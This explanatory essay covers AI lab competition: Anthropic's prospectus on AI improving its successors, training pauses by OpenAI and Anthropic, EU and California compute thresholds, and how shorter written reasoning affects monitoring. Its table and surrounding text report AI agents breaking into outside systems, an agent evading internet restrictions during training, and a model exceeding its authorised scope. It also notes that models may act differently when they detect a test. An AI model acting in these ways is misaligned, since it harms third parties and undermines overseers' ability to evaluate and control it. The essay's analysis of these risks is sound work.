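Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's central business plan is to have its AI improve its own successors, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic warns that under this plan, models could pass flaws on to later ones in ways that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. AI could also progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

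In an amended filing, Anthropic added that it might soon reach its internal threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company had not found any current model past the threshold, but admitted that it had not always noticed such acceleration immediately. Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and was considering changes to its scaling policy to keep people in control.

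Anthropic can follow both its competitive plan and its own judgement of what is safe as long as partly automating its research is enough to keep up. If a rival fully automated its research and pulled ahead, Anthropic would have to choose between them. That choice is harder because Anthropic justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that making AI safer requires more powerful AI, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* describes.

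Amodei would prefer the industry to slow down together. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match that. Mowshowitz likewise reads the prospectus to mean that any slowdown beyond the evaluators would have to cover the whole industry. Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 at a lower price than Opus 5.

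The prospectus also gives labs a selfish reason to cooperate, because each can be hurt by its rivals' mistakes. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI could bring public anger and regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business.

A slowdown agreed only by the largest laboratories would leave out many cheaper followers, but it could still make pausing less risky. In the table, the leader keeps most of its lead over a follower with a tenth of its compute, even after two months without progress, unless catch-up is very fast. Companies with similar compute are the larger threat, and the agreement would remove it. In a longer slowdown, the followers would eventually catch up, and the agreement would then have to include them.

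### Pauses during the price war

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for an agreement:

| Company | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, summer | Some cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Its models had broken into outside systems during tests | Several weeks |
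| Anthropic, 2026 | Pretraining of a new frontier model | It wanted better protection against theft | More than a month |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent had got around internet restrictions during training | Until it had added safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved |

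In August OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to the agent in the table, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites during the summer.

Anthropic's pretraining delay is probably the longest of the completed pauses, based on published durations. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reported that the company told investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The delayed model was not yet on sale, so any cost would appear later. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $5.65 billion a month. If, for illustration, a new model would raise that by 10 per cent, releasing it a month late would cost about $565 million in sales. Anthropic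 would offset some of that cost if it was short of compute and used the idle chips to serve customers.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more expensive for OpenAI, because it had already paid to train the model, which was close to release. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) also reported that Altman had signalled OpenAI would put off its stock market listing as safety risks mounted. That would delay one way of raising money, although OpenAI was still seeking private investment.

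These decisions are evidence that a company can stop despite competition, but weaker evidence that a lab would accept a long delay for the public's benefit. Most of the pauses followed break-ins that had already harmed or embarrassed the companies and attracted official attention. Anthropic's pretraining delay protected its lead, since anyone who stole the finished parameters would have the model without paying to train it. Shelving the release also made commercial sense, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

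OpenAI also kept competing on price. It cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol on 21 August, three days after announcing its two-week pause, and released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, a day after Reuters relayed the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can hold back its most capable model and still compete for customers with smaller ones, so the price war did not force OpenAI into an all-or-nothing choice about slowing down.

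### Rules based on training compute

Cheaper training also creates a problem for laws that use compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. If each chip ran at the speed DeepSeek and Meta achieved, a training run at the threshold would cost about $17 million.

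Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the 10²⁵ threshold, while Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ by Meta's count. The two models have broadly similar abilities, but the presumption covers only Llama. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, so R1 stayed far below the threshold although it roughly matched o1 in mathematics. The threshold also excludes the compute a model uses to answer, which gives a reasoning model much of its ability.

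Regulators can lower the threshold. Article 51 of the Act requires the European Commission to amend it when necessary to keep up with technological changes, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. But if the compute needed for a given capability falls 6x a year, the threshold would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations after one year and 2.8 × 10²³ after two to keep covering the same capability. A training run of the second size costs about $470,000. A threshold that low would cover universities and small companies, many of them training models that pose no danger.

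The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include its abilities and number of users. The strictest duties in California's 2025 law on frontier AI apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. This spares small companies from those duties, but it also exempts a low-cost developer whose model is nearly as capable as the leaders'.

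Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does, but a developer can't run them until there is a model to test, whereas it can estimate compute before training starts. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Wang and Soni reported that Anthropic told investors this was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Compute is therefore still useful for deciding who must run tests, as long as regulators can also require tests of models below the compute threshold.

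A threshold works best for catching the companies that reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues argued in 2023 that large developers should look for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, so that governments can prepare before the capabilities spread. Faster catch-up leaves less time to prepare. If followers take four months to catch up, a government that learns of a danger when the leader releases its model has about four months to respond.

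### Shorter written reasoning

People and monitoring software can notice a harmful plan by reading the steps that a reasoning model writes out. If a developer trains a model to solve a problem in 4,000 tokens instead of 10,000, the output cost falls by 60 per cent, and overseers have 60 per cent less to read. This makes oversight much harder if the model still makes the same decisions without writing them down, but not if it has merely stopped repeating itself.

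There is some evidence of a trade-off between cost and ease of monitoring. Guan, Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They also found that a smaller model reasoning at length could match the abilities of a larger one reasoning briefly and be easier to monitor, but at a higher total inference cost. A company under pressure to cut its cost per task would have a reason to choose the model that is harder to monitor.

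Cost is more clearly linked to shorter reasoning than to weaker oversight. Meta penalised long reasoning when it trained Muse Spark, and Anthropic let Opus 5 customers choose how much effort the model spent at a time when they were worried about their bills. Neither example shows that a company accepted weaker monitoring to match a cheaper rival, and a shorter answer to an easy question may omit nothing important.

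Competition has more clearly reduced what outsiders can read of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage, user experience and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI can still inspect the full text, but customers and independent researchers cannot.
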